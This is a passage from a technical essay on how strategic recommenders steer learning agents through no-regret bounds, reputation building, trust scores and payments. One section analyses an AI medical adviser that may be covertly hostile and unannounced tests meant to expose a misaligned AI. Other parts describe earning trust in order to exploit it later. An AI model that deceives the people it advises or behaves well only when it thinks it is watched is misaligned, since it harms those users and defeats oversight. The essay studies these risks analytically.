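Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) point out in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a no-regret algorithm with only two arms also has low swap regret. The learner can replace arm 1 with arm 2, arm 2 with arm 1, or both. Making only one of these replacements is the same as pulling a single arm throughout, so ordinary regret limits the gain from it. The gain from making both is the sum of the two separate gains, so it is also limited. This result applies to the two-arm example if the learner runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each message.

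### A record can replace commitment

In the two-arm example, a recommender without commitment earns nothing from a Bayesian learner, but it can earn almost its commitment value of 0.75 per round from a no-regret learner.

The recommender can influence the learner by using the same scheme in every round. Let δ be the learner's average regret, Reg(T)/T. Over all T rounds, the learner earns within δ per round of what the best response to that scheme would earn. On average, it behaves like a Bayesian learner who knows the scheme but sometimes makes mistakes, which together reduce its payoff by δ per round. The recommender therefore needs a scheme that still works when the learner makes mistakes of that size.

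The best scheme for a single round, which names arm 2 half the time when arm 1 is good (q_G = 1/2), won't do because it leaves the learner indifferent. A learner could refuse every recommendation of arm 2 and have no regret at all. So the recommender has to make its advice slightly better than necessary, by lowering q_G to 1/2 − ε. Following the advice is now worth 0.2ε per round to the learner, so a learner with average regret δ can refuse at most a share δ/(0.2ε) of the recommendations of arm 2. The recommender earns at least

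(0.75 − ε/2)·(1 − δ/(0.2ε)).

The recommender gives up many profitable recommendations if ε is large, but if ε is small, the learner loses so little by refusing that it can refuse often. The best compromise is ε = √(7.5δ), which guarantees 0.75 − √(7.5δ) + 2.5δ.

The general result has the same form. If V is the commitment value, a recommender who knows a bound on the learner's regret can guarantee at least

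V − C·√(Reg(T)/T)

per round, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The constant C is larger when some state is very rare, or when the recommender can make some arm the learner's best choice only by a narrow margin. The result also requires that no arm is weakly dominated, meaning that no other arm or mixture of arms does at least as well in every state. Otherwise the recommender might have no way to make its favoured arm strictly better. In the worst case it cannot avoid the square root, even by changing the scheme from round to round.

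This result applies to the long run. If the learner uses exponential weights and sees every arm's reward, Hartline's bound on the learner's regret guarantees the recommender a payoff of 0.70 per round only after nearly 50 million rounds.

Deng and colleagues proved the original version of this result for repeated games in which one player, the optimizer, faces a learner that follows a no-regret algorithm. They showed that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to its commitment value, which they call the Stackelberg value. As before, the optimizer repeats the strategy it would have committed to, with a small change that makes the desired response strictly best for the learner.

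### Low swap regret puts a ceiling on the gain

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the recommender can earn at most

V + C′·SwapReg(T)/T

per round. This holds even if the recommender knows the learner's algorithm, sees the probabilities it is about to use, and changes the scheme every round.

The proof treats each pair (s, a), where the learner heard message s and pulled arm a, as a single message. Because swap regret is low, arm a was close to the best choice on average over the rounds with that pair. This is true of every pair, so the history looks like one fixed scheme whose recommendations a Bayesian learner would be nearly willing to follow. The beliefs that this scheme produces still average to the prior, so the recommender cannot earn much more from it than from the best scheme under commitment. The argument assumes that the learner has no private information. This limit on the recommender's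 payoff can fail if the learner also reads reviews that the recommender cannot see.

In the two-arm example, the best scheme already sends the learner to arm 2 whenever arm 1 is bad. Any extra pulls of arm 2 must therefore come when arm 1 is good, and each lowers the learner's reward by 0.4. A learner with average swap regret δ makes at most δ/0.4 extra pulls per round, so it pulls arm 2 at most 0.75 + 2.5δ times per round on average.

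| Learner's average regret or swap regret, δ | Guaranteed to the recommender | Most the recommender can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.775 |
| 0.001 | 0.666 | 0.753 |
| 0.0001 | 0.723 | 0.750 |

The two bounds differ so much because some mistakes reduce the learner's payoff more than others. A mistake that takes the recommender above its commitment value reduces the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so the number of such mistakes falls in proportion to δ. A mistake that takes the recommender below that value can leave the learner's payoff almost unchanged, because the recommender's best scheme leaves the learner close to indifferent. To make refusing a recommendation worse for the learner, the recommender has to give up some of its own payoff. Balancing that sacrifice against the loss from the remaining refusals produces the square root.

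The square root also depends on regret being an average, so a learner can refuse advice for a long stretch and make up for it elsewhere. If a learner instead refuses a recommendation only when following it would gain less than δ on average, the recommender can get every recommendation followed by offering a margin slightly above δ. Its loss is then only proportional to δ. A Bayesian learner whose beliefs are always slightly wrong is one such learner.

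### The ceiling does not make advice honest

A recommender can still heavily influence a no-swap-regret learner, because the commitment value already includes that influence. In the two-arm example, the learner can end up pulling arm 2 in three quarters of rounds and earning no more than if it had ignored every message.

Such a learner could review its own record and find nothing wrong. Arm 1 was the better arm in a third of the rounds when the learner was told "pull arm 2", but over all the rounds with that message, the two arms would have given the same total reward. Swap regret compares the learner's choices with other choices it could have made on the same messages, so it doesn't include the reward the learner could have gained from more informative messages.

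Low swap regret guarantees good advice in Ramalingam and colleagues' problem only because the arms' values there change slowly or not at all. When the state changes at random every round, the recommender can offset bad advice in one state with good advice in another within a single learner's history.

### How to exploit a mean-based learner

A recommender can do better than its commitment value against a learner that is no-regret but mean-based. The idea comes from 2018 work on auctions by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller faces a buyer who bids using such an algorithm. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes the strategy, in which the seller starts with low prices, so that high bids build up a good record, then raises prices while the buyer keeps bidding high.

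Deng and colleagues extended this to general games. In their example, the learner has three actions and the optimizer's commitment value is 0. The optimizer earns about 1 per round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second.

The same trick works with messages. Suppose a bank advises a saver, who can hold bonds, stocks or cash. In each round the economy is equally likely to be in a recession or a boom, and only the bank knows which it is when the saver chooses. The bank lends out any cash the saver holds, which earns the bank money in a boom and loses it money in a recession.

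| Asset | Saver's reward (recession, boom) | Bank's payoff (recession, boom) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | (0.1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Stocks | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Cash | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The bank's commitment value is 0 because a Bayesian saver holds cash only if the probability of a boom is at most one half. At those probabilities, the bank's average payoff from cash is at most 0.

Now suppose the saver learns from experience. After each round they see what every asset earned and add it to that asset's total for the message the bank sent, "blue" or "green". To keep the counts exact, we assume that the saver always picks the asset with the highest total for the current message, and that each of the two states occurs in 2,000 of the 4,000 rounds.

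In the first 2,000 rounds, the bank says "blue" in every recession and "green" in every boom. The saver learns to hold bonds after "blue" and stocks after "green", and the bank earns nothing. The bank then reverses the code for the remaining 2,000 rounds.

| Rounds | Message | Economy | Saver holds | Totals at the end (bonds, stocks, cash) | Bank earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, 1,000 rounds | Blue | Recession | Bonds | (100, −1,000, 0) | 0 |
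| First half, 1,000 rounds | Green | Boom | Stocks | (−1,000, 1,000, 0) | 0 |
| Second half, first 100 blue rounds | Blue | Boom | Bonds | (0, −900, 0) | 0 |
| Second half, other 900 blue rounds | Blue | Boom | Cash | (−900, 0, 0) | 900 |
| Second half, 1,000 rounds | Green | Recession | Stocks | (−900, 0, 0) | 0 |

The profit comes from the "blue" rounds in the second half. Bonds had only a small lead, so the saver gives them up after 100 bad rounds. Stocks are now the best choice, but 1,000 recessions have left them with such a bad record that it takes the whole second half to recover. The saver therefore settles on cash during a boom, which is what the bank wants. After "green", the good record of stocks lasts until the end, so the saver never holds cash in a recession.

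The bank earns 900 over 4,000 rounds, or 0.225 per round. In a long enough game, any mean-based saver would behave nearly the same way, including one who used EXP3 and saw only the return on the asset they held. If bonds had a smaller advantage in a recession, the saver would give them up sooner, and the bank's average would approach 0.25.

The saver gains 1,100 in the first half and loses it in the second, so they earn 0 in total. They have no regret, because holding cash or stocks after either message would also have earned 0, and holding bonds would have lost 900. But they do have swap regret, because stocks would have earned 900 in the 900 rounds when they held cash after "blue". A no-swap-regret saver would have noticed this and switched, which would have ended the bank's profit.

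### Where exploitation stops

Low regret still gives the learner some protection. A no-regret learner earns at least about as much as it would by ignoring the recommender, because one way to respond to messages is to pull the same arm after all of them. The saver's total of 0 is the most they could have expected without advice, but they would have earned 2,200 with honest advice.

This protection is enough when the two sides are directly opposed, so that the recommender gains exactly what the learner loses. Deng and colleagues show that in this case no strategy earns the recommender more than the commitment value against any no-regret learner, because keeping the learner's reward up limits the recommender's payoff. In the bank example, the interests conflict only in part, and the bank can profit without pushing the saver below what they would have earned alone.

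The recommender also needs at least three arms to exploit the learner, because with two arms low regret implies low swap regret. The shop that wants to sell one of two brands of headphones could still earn its commitment value from a no-regret customer, but it would gain nothing in the long run by building up trust and then abusing it.

Hartline treats this difference as one of manipulability. A strategic opponent can manipulate some no-regret algorithms to earn more than the commitment value, but it cannot do this against any no-swap-regret algorithm.

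### Whether exploited learners are bad learners

Durmann and Kleber argue that a mean-based learner can be exploited even when it learns well. They show that the exploited learner's regret in the example by Deng and colleagues grows more slowly than T, so it performs well by the usual standard. They also prove that a version of EXP3 is both mean-based and no-regret under bandit feedback, even if the learner doesn't know how long the game will last.

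Neither the no-regret property nor the mean-based property implies the other. Durmann and Kleber construct two arms whose rewards alternate so that whichever arm has just taken a narrow lead gives a reward of 0 in the next round. A mean-based learner that reacts to very small leads picks the wrong arm almost every time, and its regret grows in proportion to T. A mean-based learner that ignores small leads can also have high regret, because the definition of mean-based allows it to pick either arm when their total rewards are close.

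Under bandit feedback, a mean-based learner's threshold γ can shrink no faster than the order of 1/√t after t rounds, because the learner must keep pulling arms that look bad to find out whether they have improved.

Durmann and Kleber think mean-based learners are exploitable because their definition specifies so precisely what they will do next, and anyone who knows an opponent's algorithm has an advantage. Predictability explains only part of the bank's profit. The bank does have to know roughly when the saver will give up bonds, but the ceiling on what a recommender can earn from a no-swap-regret learner holds even when the recommender knows that learner's algorithm completely. The saver is also exploitable because they don't check whether cash was a good choice in the rounds when they chose it. Durmann and Kleber note that mean-based learning seems incompatible with stronger notions of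 regret.

### The best exploiting strategy is hard to find

The bank's simple plan may not be the most profitable one. Deng and colleagues describe the search for the best plan as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's next choice depends almost entirely on its running totals, which can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per action. The space is divided into regions according to which action has the highest total. Each move by the optimizer shifts the point, and the optimizer's payoff depends on which regions the point passes through and how long it stays in each. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path.

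Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can get within c per round of the optimizer's best sequence of actions in every game. This holds for every deterministic, mean-based learning rule whose threshold shrinks fast enough, even if the optimizer designs its algorithm for that rule. Letting the optimizer randomise over its actions does not help. Assos, Dagan and colleagues had previously established hardness only for follow the leader and exponential weights.

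The proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked, which is known to be hard. In the game it constructs, each point is an opportunity that the optimizer has to activate, by building up the learner's totals, before it can collect a reward. Similarly, the bank spends 2,000 unprofitable rounds preparing the saver. If the optimizer activates two linked points, the learner is drawn to other actions that limit the reward. An optimizer that earned close to the maximum would therefore have found a large set of unlinked points.

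If the two players are directly opposed, the problem is easy. The optimizer can play its best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round, and its total payoff is then within the learner's regret bound of the best possible.

This hardness result gives a learner little protection in practice. It applies to finding the best plan in worst-case games, where the number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. The bank needed no difficult computation to earn 0.225 per round more than its commitment value. The result is also about players who choose actions, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do not show that it extends to a recommender who can only send messages.

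### When the recommender is learning too

The bank knew the payoffs, the prior and the saver's learning rule, but a real recommender may have to discover what works while the learner is adapting to it. Sreenivas and Larson simulated this case with the professor and the recruiter, who both learned by a version of UCB that discounts old observations. The professor made no commitment and did not know in advance how the recruiter would respond, but still earned an average payoff of 0.54, about 60% of the way from the full-disclosure payoff (0.33) to the commitment value (0.67).

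We can combine this figure with the recruiter's average payoff of 0.06 to work out what share of the strong and weak students the recruiter hired. The professor's payoff is the share of students hired, and the recruiter's is the share of strong students hired minus the share of weak ones, with all shares taken out of the total number of students. Strong hires were therefore about 30 per cent of all students, and weak hires about 24 per cent. Since a third of the students were strong, the recruiter hired roughly nine in ten of the strong students and more than a third of the weak ones.

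Under both full disclosure and the best scheme, the recruiter would hire every strong student, and the two payoffs would add up to 0.67. In the simulation they add up to 0.60 because the recruiter turned down some strong students, so part of the recruiter's loss was not a gain for the other player.

The bounds for no-regret learners don't strictly apply here. UCB has no guarantee against an opponent who changes its scheme, and a learner that discounts old observations at a fixed rate never stops exploring. Still, the recruiter has only two actions, and the professor's payoff stayed below the upper bound that holds against a two-action no-regret learner. Continued exploration probably explains part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.67. The professor also has to find a scheme close to the point at which the recruiter stops hiring, and each time the professor goes past that point, the recruiter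 learns to trust the recommendation less.

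## Learners who judge how far to trust the recommender

In Sreenivas and Larson's simulations, the recruiter did not account for why some of the professor's recommendations turned out badly. A real recruiter would probably wonder whether the professor was honest. A learner who reasons this way uses the results of past advice to judge both the recommender and the arms, so the recommender can gain by managing its reputation.

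### Influence from doubt about motives

In the two-arm example, a recommender without commitment has no influence if the learner knows it earns a commission on arm 2. Suppose instead that the learner is unsure. With probability λ the recommender is honest and names the better arm. Otherwise it is biased and always names arm 2. After hearing "pull arm 2", the learner thinks arm 1 is good with probability

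(1 − λ)/(2 − λ),

which is at most 1/3 if λ is at least 1/2. A learner who thinks honesty at least as likely as bias therefore follows the advice, and a biased recommender gets arm 2 pulled every time.

A biased recommender can get more than the commitment value of 0.75 because that value limits only the average over all the recommenders the learner might be facing. If λ is 1/2, the learner pulls arm 2 half the time with an honest recommender and always with a biased one, so the average is 0.75. A single committed recommender would have to hold back from recommending arm 2 some of the time, but here the honest recommenders do that.

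Suppose the two meet repeatedly, the state of arm 1 changes at random each round, and the learner's trust λ starts at 0.8. A biased recommender recommends arm 2 twice as often as an honest one, so each recommendation of arm 2 halves the odds of honesty. Trust falls from 0.80 to 0.67, then to 0.50 and 0.33, so the learner follows the first three recommendations and ignores the fourth. A biased recommender could keep its influence longer by occasionally recommending arm 1. The learner can judge honesty only from these frequencies, because arm 2 pays 0.4 on average whether or not the advice was honest. In most models of reputation, the learner has an easier task because it finds out after each round which choice would have been best.

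### Telling the truth until it pays to lie

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a learner who must decide whether to trust an adviser. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the learner's interests, or an enemy, who has opposite interests. A Bayesian learner would ignore a known enemy. But if the learner doesn't know which the adviser is, an enemy can gain credibility by giving accurate advice and later, in Sobel's phrase, "cash in" on it by misleading the learner.

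A two-round example shows when this is worthwhile. In each round, one of two arms gives a reward and the other gives nothing. The reward is 1 in round 1 and 5 in round 2. Each arm is equally likely to be the rewarding one, and only the recommender knows which it is. After each round, the learner finds out whether the advice was right. The learner initially assigns probability 0.6 to the recommender being a friend, who always tells the truth.

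| Recommender's behaviour | Learner's reward in round 1 | Learner's expected reward in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Friend | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Enemy who lies in round 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Enemy who lies only in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An enemy who lies in round 1 exposes itself, so the learner ignores it in round 2 and gets 2.5 on average by guessing. The enemy does more harm by telling the truth in round 1, which gives the learner 1, and lying in round 2, which deprives the learner of 5. Even a learner who expects this does best to follow the advice in both rounds. True advice in round 1 doesn't help the learner tell a friend from an enemy, because both would give it. The advice in round 2 is therefore still right with probability 0.6, and following it is worth 3 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Over both rounds the learner expects 4, compared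 with 3 without the recommender, but it gets only 1 if the recommender is an enemy.

The enemy waits whenever the second stake is more than twice the first. A very small trial is therefore a poor test of someone's motives. If the learner could divide the total stake of 6 between the rounds, it would do best to put slightly more than 2 in the first. The enemy would then lie at once, and the learner's expected total would rise to almost 4.4.

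A more suspicious learner gets some information even with stakes of 1 and 5. If the chance of a friend is only 0.4, an enemy who always told the truth in round 1 would not have enough credibility to exploit in round 2. In equilibrium, the enemy lies a third of the time in round 1. True advice in round 1 raises the learner's trust from 40 to 50 per cent, and the learner then follows the second recommendation 70 per cent of the time. That rate makes the enemy indifferent between lying in round 1 and waiting until round 2. The learner's expected total payoff is 3.3.

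*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) describes two real cases of the tactic of earning trust in order to exploit it later. In the Second World War, the Germans took control of a Soviet spy network and sent Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a decisive moment. In the other case, taken from Robert Cialdini's book on influence, a waiter called Vincent would tell the first diner in a large party that their chosen starter wasn't good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. The party then trusted him when he recommended the most expensive wine.

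In the two-round example, a single lie ends the relationship. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as financial gurus. If a friend's advice is right only 75 per cent of the time and an enemy always reverses its information, one wrong recommendation lowers trust only from 60 per cent to 33 per cent, because a friend might have made the same mistake. If an enemy reverses its information half the time, trust falls only to 43 per cent. Benabou and Laroque find that opportunistic insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public fully finding them out, and suggest that restrictions on insider trading may be necessary.

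### Honest recommenders who hold back

In Sobel's model, a friend never looks like an enemy by telling the truth, because the enemy has no fixed favourite. But when some recommenders earn a commission on one option, an honest recommender who suggests that option may look biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice. If she says what she thinks, policymakers may discount her advice on other questions, so she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement.

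In Morris's model the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability γ. The decision maker hears the adviser's message, 0 or 1, and tries to choose a number as close as possible to the state, so its best choice is the probability it gives to state 1. A good adviser has the same aim, while a biased one always wants a higher number. The state then becomes public, the decision maker revises its opinion of the adviser, and the two play a second round with a new state.

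Suppose γ is 3/4, the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased, and a biased adviser always says 1. If a good adviser truthfully says 1 and proves right, Bayes's rule gives the probability that she is good as

(½ × ¾)/(½ × ¾ + ½ × 1) = 3/7.

If she honestly says 1 and is correct, the adviser's reputation still falls from 50 per cent to 43 per cent. If she says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 20 per cent. Saying 0 raises it to 100 per cent whatever the state is. Morris proves that in every equilibrium where messages carry information, both kinds of adviser have a reputational reason to say 0, even if they are certain that the state is 1.

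A good adviser doesn't value her reputation for its own sake in this model. She wants the decision maker to listen to her next time. With the numbers above, falsely saying 0 increases the expected squared error of the first decision by 0.22 and reduces that of the second by only about 0.019. She therefore stays honest unless the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first. (This assumes a biased adviser who cares equally about both rounds, and who therefore does always say 1.)

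Morris shows that if the second decision matters enough, the first message conveys no information. As good advisers say 0 more often, a message of 1 becomes stronger evidence of bias and a message of 0 reveals less about the state. A false 0 then does less damage to the current decision, so good advisers are more tempted to send one. In the end the decision maker learns nothing about the state or the adviser, so the good adviser's attempt to protect her reputation fails.

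Paying attention to an adviser's reputation can leave the decision maker better or worse off. A biased adviser may give less biased advice in the first round, and the decision maker may learn whom to trust in the second round. Both benefits disappear if good advisers stop giving useful advice.

The result depends on the adviser having imperfect information that nobody can check. If her signal were always correct, or if she could later prove what she had seen, concern for reputation could keep both types honest. Many recommenders have no such proof. For example, a shop assistant who sincerely prefers the high-margin headphones can't show that the preference is sincere, and a customer worried about commissions will trust the assistant less for recommending them.

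### Trust as a running score

Simpler models leave out the learner's reasoning about motives and represent its trust as a number that rises and falls. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (Dütting, Henzinger and Weber, 2018) models a recommender that earns a fixed fee whenever someone buys a product it recommends. The probability of a sale starts at p₀, and each failed recommendation multiplies it by a loss rate l below 1. The recommender decides only when to recommend, since the model treats all products alike.

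With p₀ = 0.5 and l = 0.66, a recommender with an unlimited number of products to recommend makes only about 2.2 sales on average. At trust level p, it makes an average of p/(1 − p) sales before its next failure, and the sum of these averages stays finite as trust falls. The paper's closed formula gives 2.9 because it holds 1 − p fixed as trust falls, but its numerical result is 2.25. Even if every sale restores trust to its initial level, the average total rises only to about 5, because after each sale there is a 17 per cent chance that failures will reduce trust so quickly that no further sale occurs.

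The recommender can earn without limit only if trust also recovers when it doesn't recommend anything. Suppose each product it doesn't recommend multiplies the probability of a sale by 1.33, up to the initial 0.5, and a sale still restores trust fully. Recommending every third product then keeps the probability at 0.5, so the recommender makes an average of one sale for every six products indefinitely. Recommending every second product sells more at first, but trust doesn't quite recover between failures, and total sales level off at about 120. Dütting and colleagues compare this loss of trust with "banner blindness", where web users have seen so many advertisements that they stop noticing them.

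When a recommendation fails, these users lose as much trust in an honest but unlucky recommender as in a dishonest one. A single sale restores the lost trust in either case.

Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, put a trust score into a bandit problem. In each round a policy-maker recommends an arm. The learner follows the recommendation with a probability equal to its current trust and otherwise makes its own choice. It has a private set of arms that it considers reasonable. Its trust is

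(1 + n₁)/(2 + n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ counts past recommendations of arms in this set and n₂ counts all others. Trust therefore starts at 1/2, and it reaches 2/3 after three recommendations from the set and one from outside it.

The policy-maker wants to maximise the learner's reward. Even so, Cai and Zhang show that UCB, which performs well when the learner always obeys, can fail badly. It recommends too many unpromising arms early on, trust falls almost to zero, and the learner goes back to its own inferior choices. In the worst case, regret over H rounds is at least of order H/√(log H), which is nearly proportional to H. Their alternative first recommends every arm repeatedly and uses the learner's compliance to work out which recommendations damage trust. It then explores only the remaining arms. This brings regret back to order √(KH), ignoring logarithmic factors, for a wide range of H.

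This solution assumes that the learner's set contains a best arm, so recommending arms from that set can both build trust and find the best arm. A misaligned recommender could use the same two stages to find the arms it can recommend safely and then promote the one that gives it the highest payoff. If its favoured arm is in the set, it can recommend that arm every time. Over 1,000 rounds the learner would refuse only six or seven times on average, and the learner's trust would keep rising however low the arm's rewards were, because the trust formula doesn't include rewards.

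When the favoured arm is outside the set, each recommendation of it lowers the learner's trust. If the learner never picks this arm on its own, a recommender that alternates between a trusted arm and its favourite keeps trust near 1/2, so the learner pulls the favourite in about a quarter of all rounds. The recommender does better by naming only trusted arms for the first 37 per cent of the rounds and only its favourite after that, which raises the share to about 37 per cent. The best plan again builds credibility first and uses it later, as Sobel's enemy does, although this learner never considers the recommender's motives.

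### Limiting what an unknown adviser can affect

A learner who doesn't know whether the adviser shares its goals can also limit what the adviser influences. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this for an AI system that advises on medical treatment and may be either fully aligned with its users or directly opposed to them.

In their example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40 per cent of patients. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly, loses 1 for each it treats wrongly, and gets 0 for each it leaves untreated. Without more information, it treats nobody. The hospital then gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

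In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report is consistent with the overall share of patients that the hospital already knows need treatment. The hospital then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

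The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing an attribute that picks out a smaller group. If the attribute separates 19 per cent of patients from the other 81, the AI can no longer get the larger group treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would exceed 40 per cent of all patients. The hospital can then gain or lose at most 0.19 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang call this kind of compromise a hedge point, and find that it arises when between one third and two thirds of a group need treatment. In the example, the hospital should tell the AI nothing unless it gives the best case more weight than the worst. It should use the smaller group if the best case gets up to about twice the weight of the worst, and the full attribute if the best case gets more than that.

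If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hospital should rely on the AI either fully or not at all, depending on whether it gives more weight to the possible harm or the possible benefit. This is because each extra patient the AI can affect adds equally to both.

This analysis deliberately considers the worst case, in which the AI is hostile and the attribute happens to give it the greatest scope for harm. It also covers only one decision, so the hospital never learns from results whether the AI is aligned.

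For repeated decisions, Fudenberg and Liang point to a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to test an AI without letting it know whether a task is real. Such tests can expose a misaligned AI or make it behave well to avoid detection. The two-round example suggests why concealment helps. If an enemy recommender doesn't know which round has the stake of 5, it expects a stake of 3 in each, so waiting is no longer worthwhile and it lies immediately. The learner's expected total rises from 4 to 4.2 overall, and from 1 to 1.5 if the recommender is an enemy.

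### How people respond to deceptive advisers

Ettinger and Jehiel tested Sobel's theory in a laboratory. Each receiver played 20 rounds with the same sender. In every round, the sender knew whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the state, and then learned the state. In the main version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the state. Round 5 counted five times as much as any other round.

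In equilibrium, about 14 per cent of the human senders would tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. In the experiment about 28 per cent did, and they earned more than senders who used other tactics. In theory all the tactics that senders use should earn the same, because receivers should be suspicious enough in round 5 to remove any advantage from lying late. Ettinger and Jehiel report that most receivers who had seen no lie were not cautious in that round.

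The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lied half the time on average. A receiver who assumes that this rate applies in every round halves the odds that the sender is human after each true message. After four true messages, the probability that the sender is a truthful computer has risen from 20 to 80 per cent, so the receiver sees only a 10 per cent chance of a lie in round 5. Ettinger and Jehiel find that a model in which three quarters of participants reason this crudely describes the results well. In that model, a receiver who understood how senders time their lies would put the chance of a lie in round 5 at 50 per cent.

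Standard theory also predicts that the tactic will be more common if round 5 matters more and less common if there are fewer truthful computers, but neither change made much difference. Telling receivers what human senders wanted hardly affected behaviour in the first two games, though people learned something from playing more. Receivers were given an average lying rate, which customers rarely have for their advisers, and this may explain part of their mistake by encouraging them to apply the average to every round.

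### A bonus for following advice

Advice can also change how people learn from their own results. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (2011), Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues gave 21 people a bandit problem with four decks of cards. Each deck had the same pattern of gains and losses as one other deck. Before starting, each participant received a form on which a previous player had marked a deck to choose. The advisers had an incentive to advise well, and 16 of the 21 participants received good advice.

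Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5 per cent of the time and an otherwise identical deck 21.5 per cent. The gap lasted throughout the experiment, although participants received the advice only once and saw the result of every choice. Those who received bad advice chose good decks less often in the first half. By the second half, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

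Biele and colleagues compared several explanations. In a standard learning model, a person keeps an estimate Q of each deck's value and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new reward r. Advice could raise the initial estimate for the recommended deck, which they call the prior model. Or it could add a fixed bonus b to every reward from that deck, so that

Q ← Q + η(r + b − Q).

The two models predict different long-run behaviour. If η is 0.1, an initial advantage of 0.5 shrinks to 0.06 after 20 pulls, whereas with a bonus, the estimate settles at the deck's true average plus b.

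The bonus model fitted the choices much better than the prior model alone, and by one standard criterion it was about 40 times as likely as a model in which advice had no effect. A model with both a bonus and a higher initial estimate did about equally well. Versions in which the bonus applied only to gains or only to losses fitted worse, as did versions in which the bonus grew after good advice and shrank after bad. Brain scans also supported the bonus model. Activity in the septal area and the left caudate, which respond to rewards, rose more after gains and fell less after losses when participants had followed the advice.

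Doll and colleagues (2009) found a related effect with wrong instructions, which continued to influence people's choices after their own experience had contradicted them.

In simulations by Biele and colleagues where advice was equally likely to be good or bad, learners who gave the recommended option a bonus usually earned more than learners who only started with a higher estimate of it. The bonus helped them stay with good options and did less damage after bad advice in easy tasks. It did worse when the task was hard and the bonus was large enough to make a bad recommended option seem better than the best one, which are the conditions a misaligned recommender would look for.

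Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5, arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.4, and a single recommendation of arm 2 adds a bonus of 0.2 to every reward the learner sees from it. The learner's estimate for arm 2 settles at 0.6, so a learner who mostly pulls the arm with the highest estimate will keep choosing arm 2 and lose an average of 0.1 in true reward each time. More experience doesn't correct the estimate, because every new reward from arm 2 includes the bonus. A no-regret algorithm wouldn't protect the learner either if it used the inflated rewards, because its regret would be low when measured by those rewards while its true regret grew every round.

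A recommender that knew the size of the bonus, b, could recommend whichever arm gives it the highest payoff among those whose average reward to the learner is within b of the best. It would need neither commitment nor a good reputation after the first message. The learner's average loss could approach b per round but not exceed it, because an arm that falls short by more than b eventually looks worse than the best arm even with the bonus.

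The experiment doesn't show that people would stay this loyal to a biased recommender. The participants knew their advisers had an incentive to help them and received only one recommendation, so they had little reason to doubt the advisers' motives. Only five received bad advice, too few to show reliably whether bad advice shrinks the bonus. A customer who discovered the commission might stop adding a bonus, or even rate an option lower because it was recommended.

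## Steering by payments, menus and altered rewards

In the card experiment by Biele and colleagues, participants mentally added a bonus to the recommended deck, so the adviser paid nothing for it. A recommender with money can add a real bonus to any arm. Some recommenders can also choose which arms the learner sees, or change the reward it sees after a pull. These methods can work even on a learner who ignores advice, but they differ in what the recommender has to spend and what it has to know.

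### Paying for a pull

Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study a principal who pays an agent to pull particular arms, as a shopping site does with discounts and coupons. Each round goes as follows:

1. The principal announces a payment of zero or more for each arm.
2. The agent adds each payment to its own estimate of that arm's reward and pulls the arm with the highest total.
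3. The agent receives the arm's reward and the payment.
4. The principal receives its own reward from that arm, minus the payment. It sees which arm the agent pulled, but not the agent's reward.

If μ̂_a is the agent's estimate of arm a's mean reward, the least payment that gets arm a pulled is

π*_a = max_b μ̂_b − μ̂_a,

plus a tiny amount to break the tie. The principal only has to cover the gap between arm a and the arm the agent likes best.

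In the two-arm example, the learner expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, so it will pull arm 2 every time for a payment just above 0.1. The recommender keeps about 0.9 of its commission of 1, compared with the 0.75 it could earn from the best advice. It doesn't need to commit to a signalling scheme or know whether arm 1 is good, and the learner only has to believe it will be paid.

With a commission of c per pull, advice earns 0.75c and paying earns c − 0.1, so the recommender should pay only if c is above 0.4. Adding advice to payments can't reduce the cost of getting arm 2 pulled every time. If the recommender used the best signalling scheme and paid only in the quarter of rounds when it would otherwise name arm 1, the learner would know in those rounds that arm 1 was good and would ask for 0.4. That averages 0.1 per round, the same as paying without advice.

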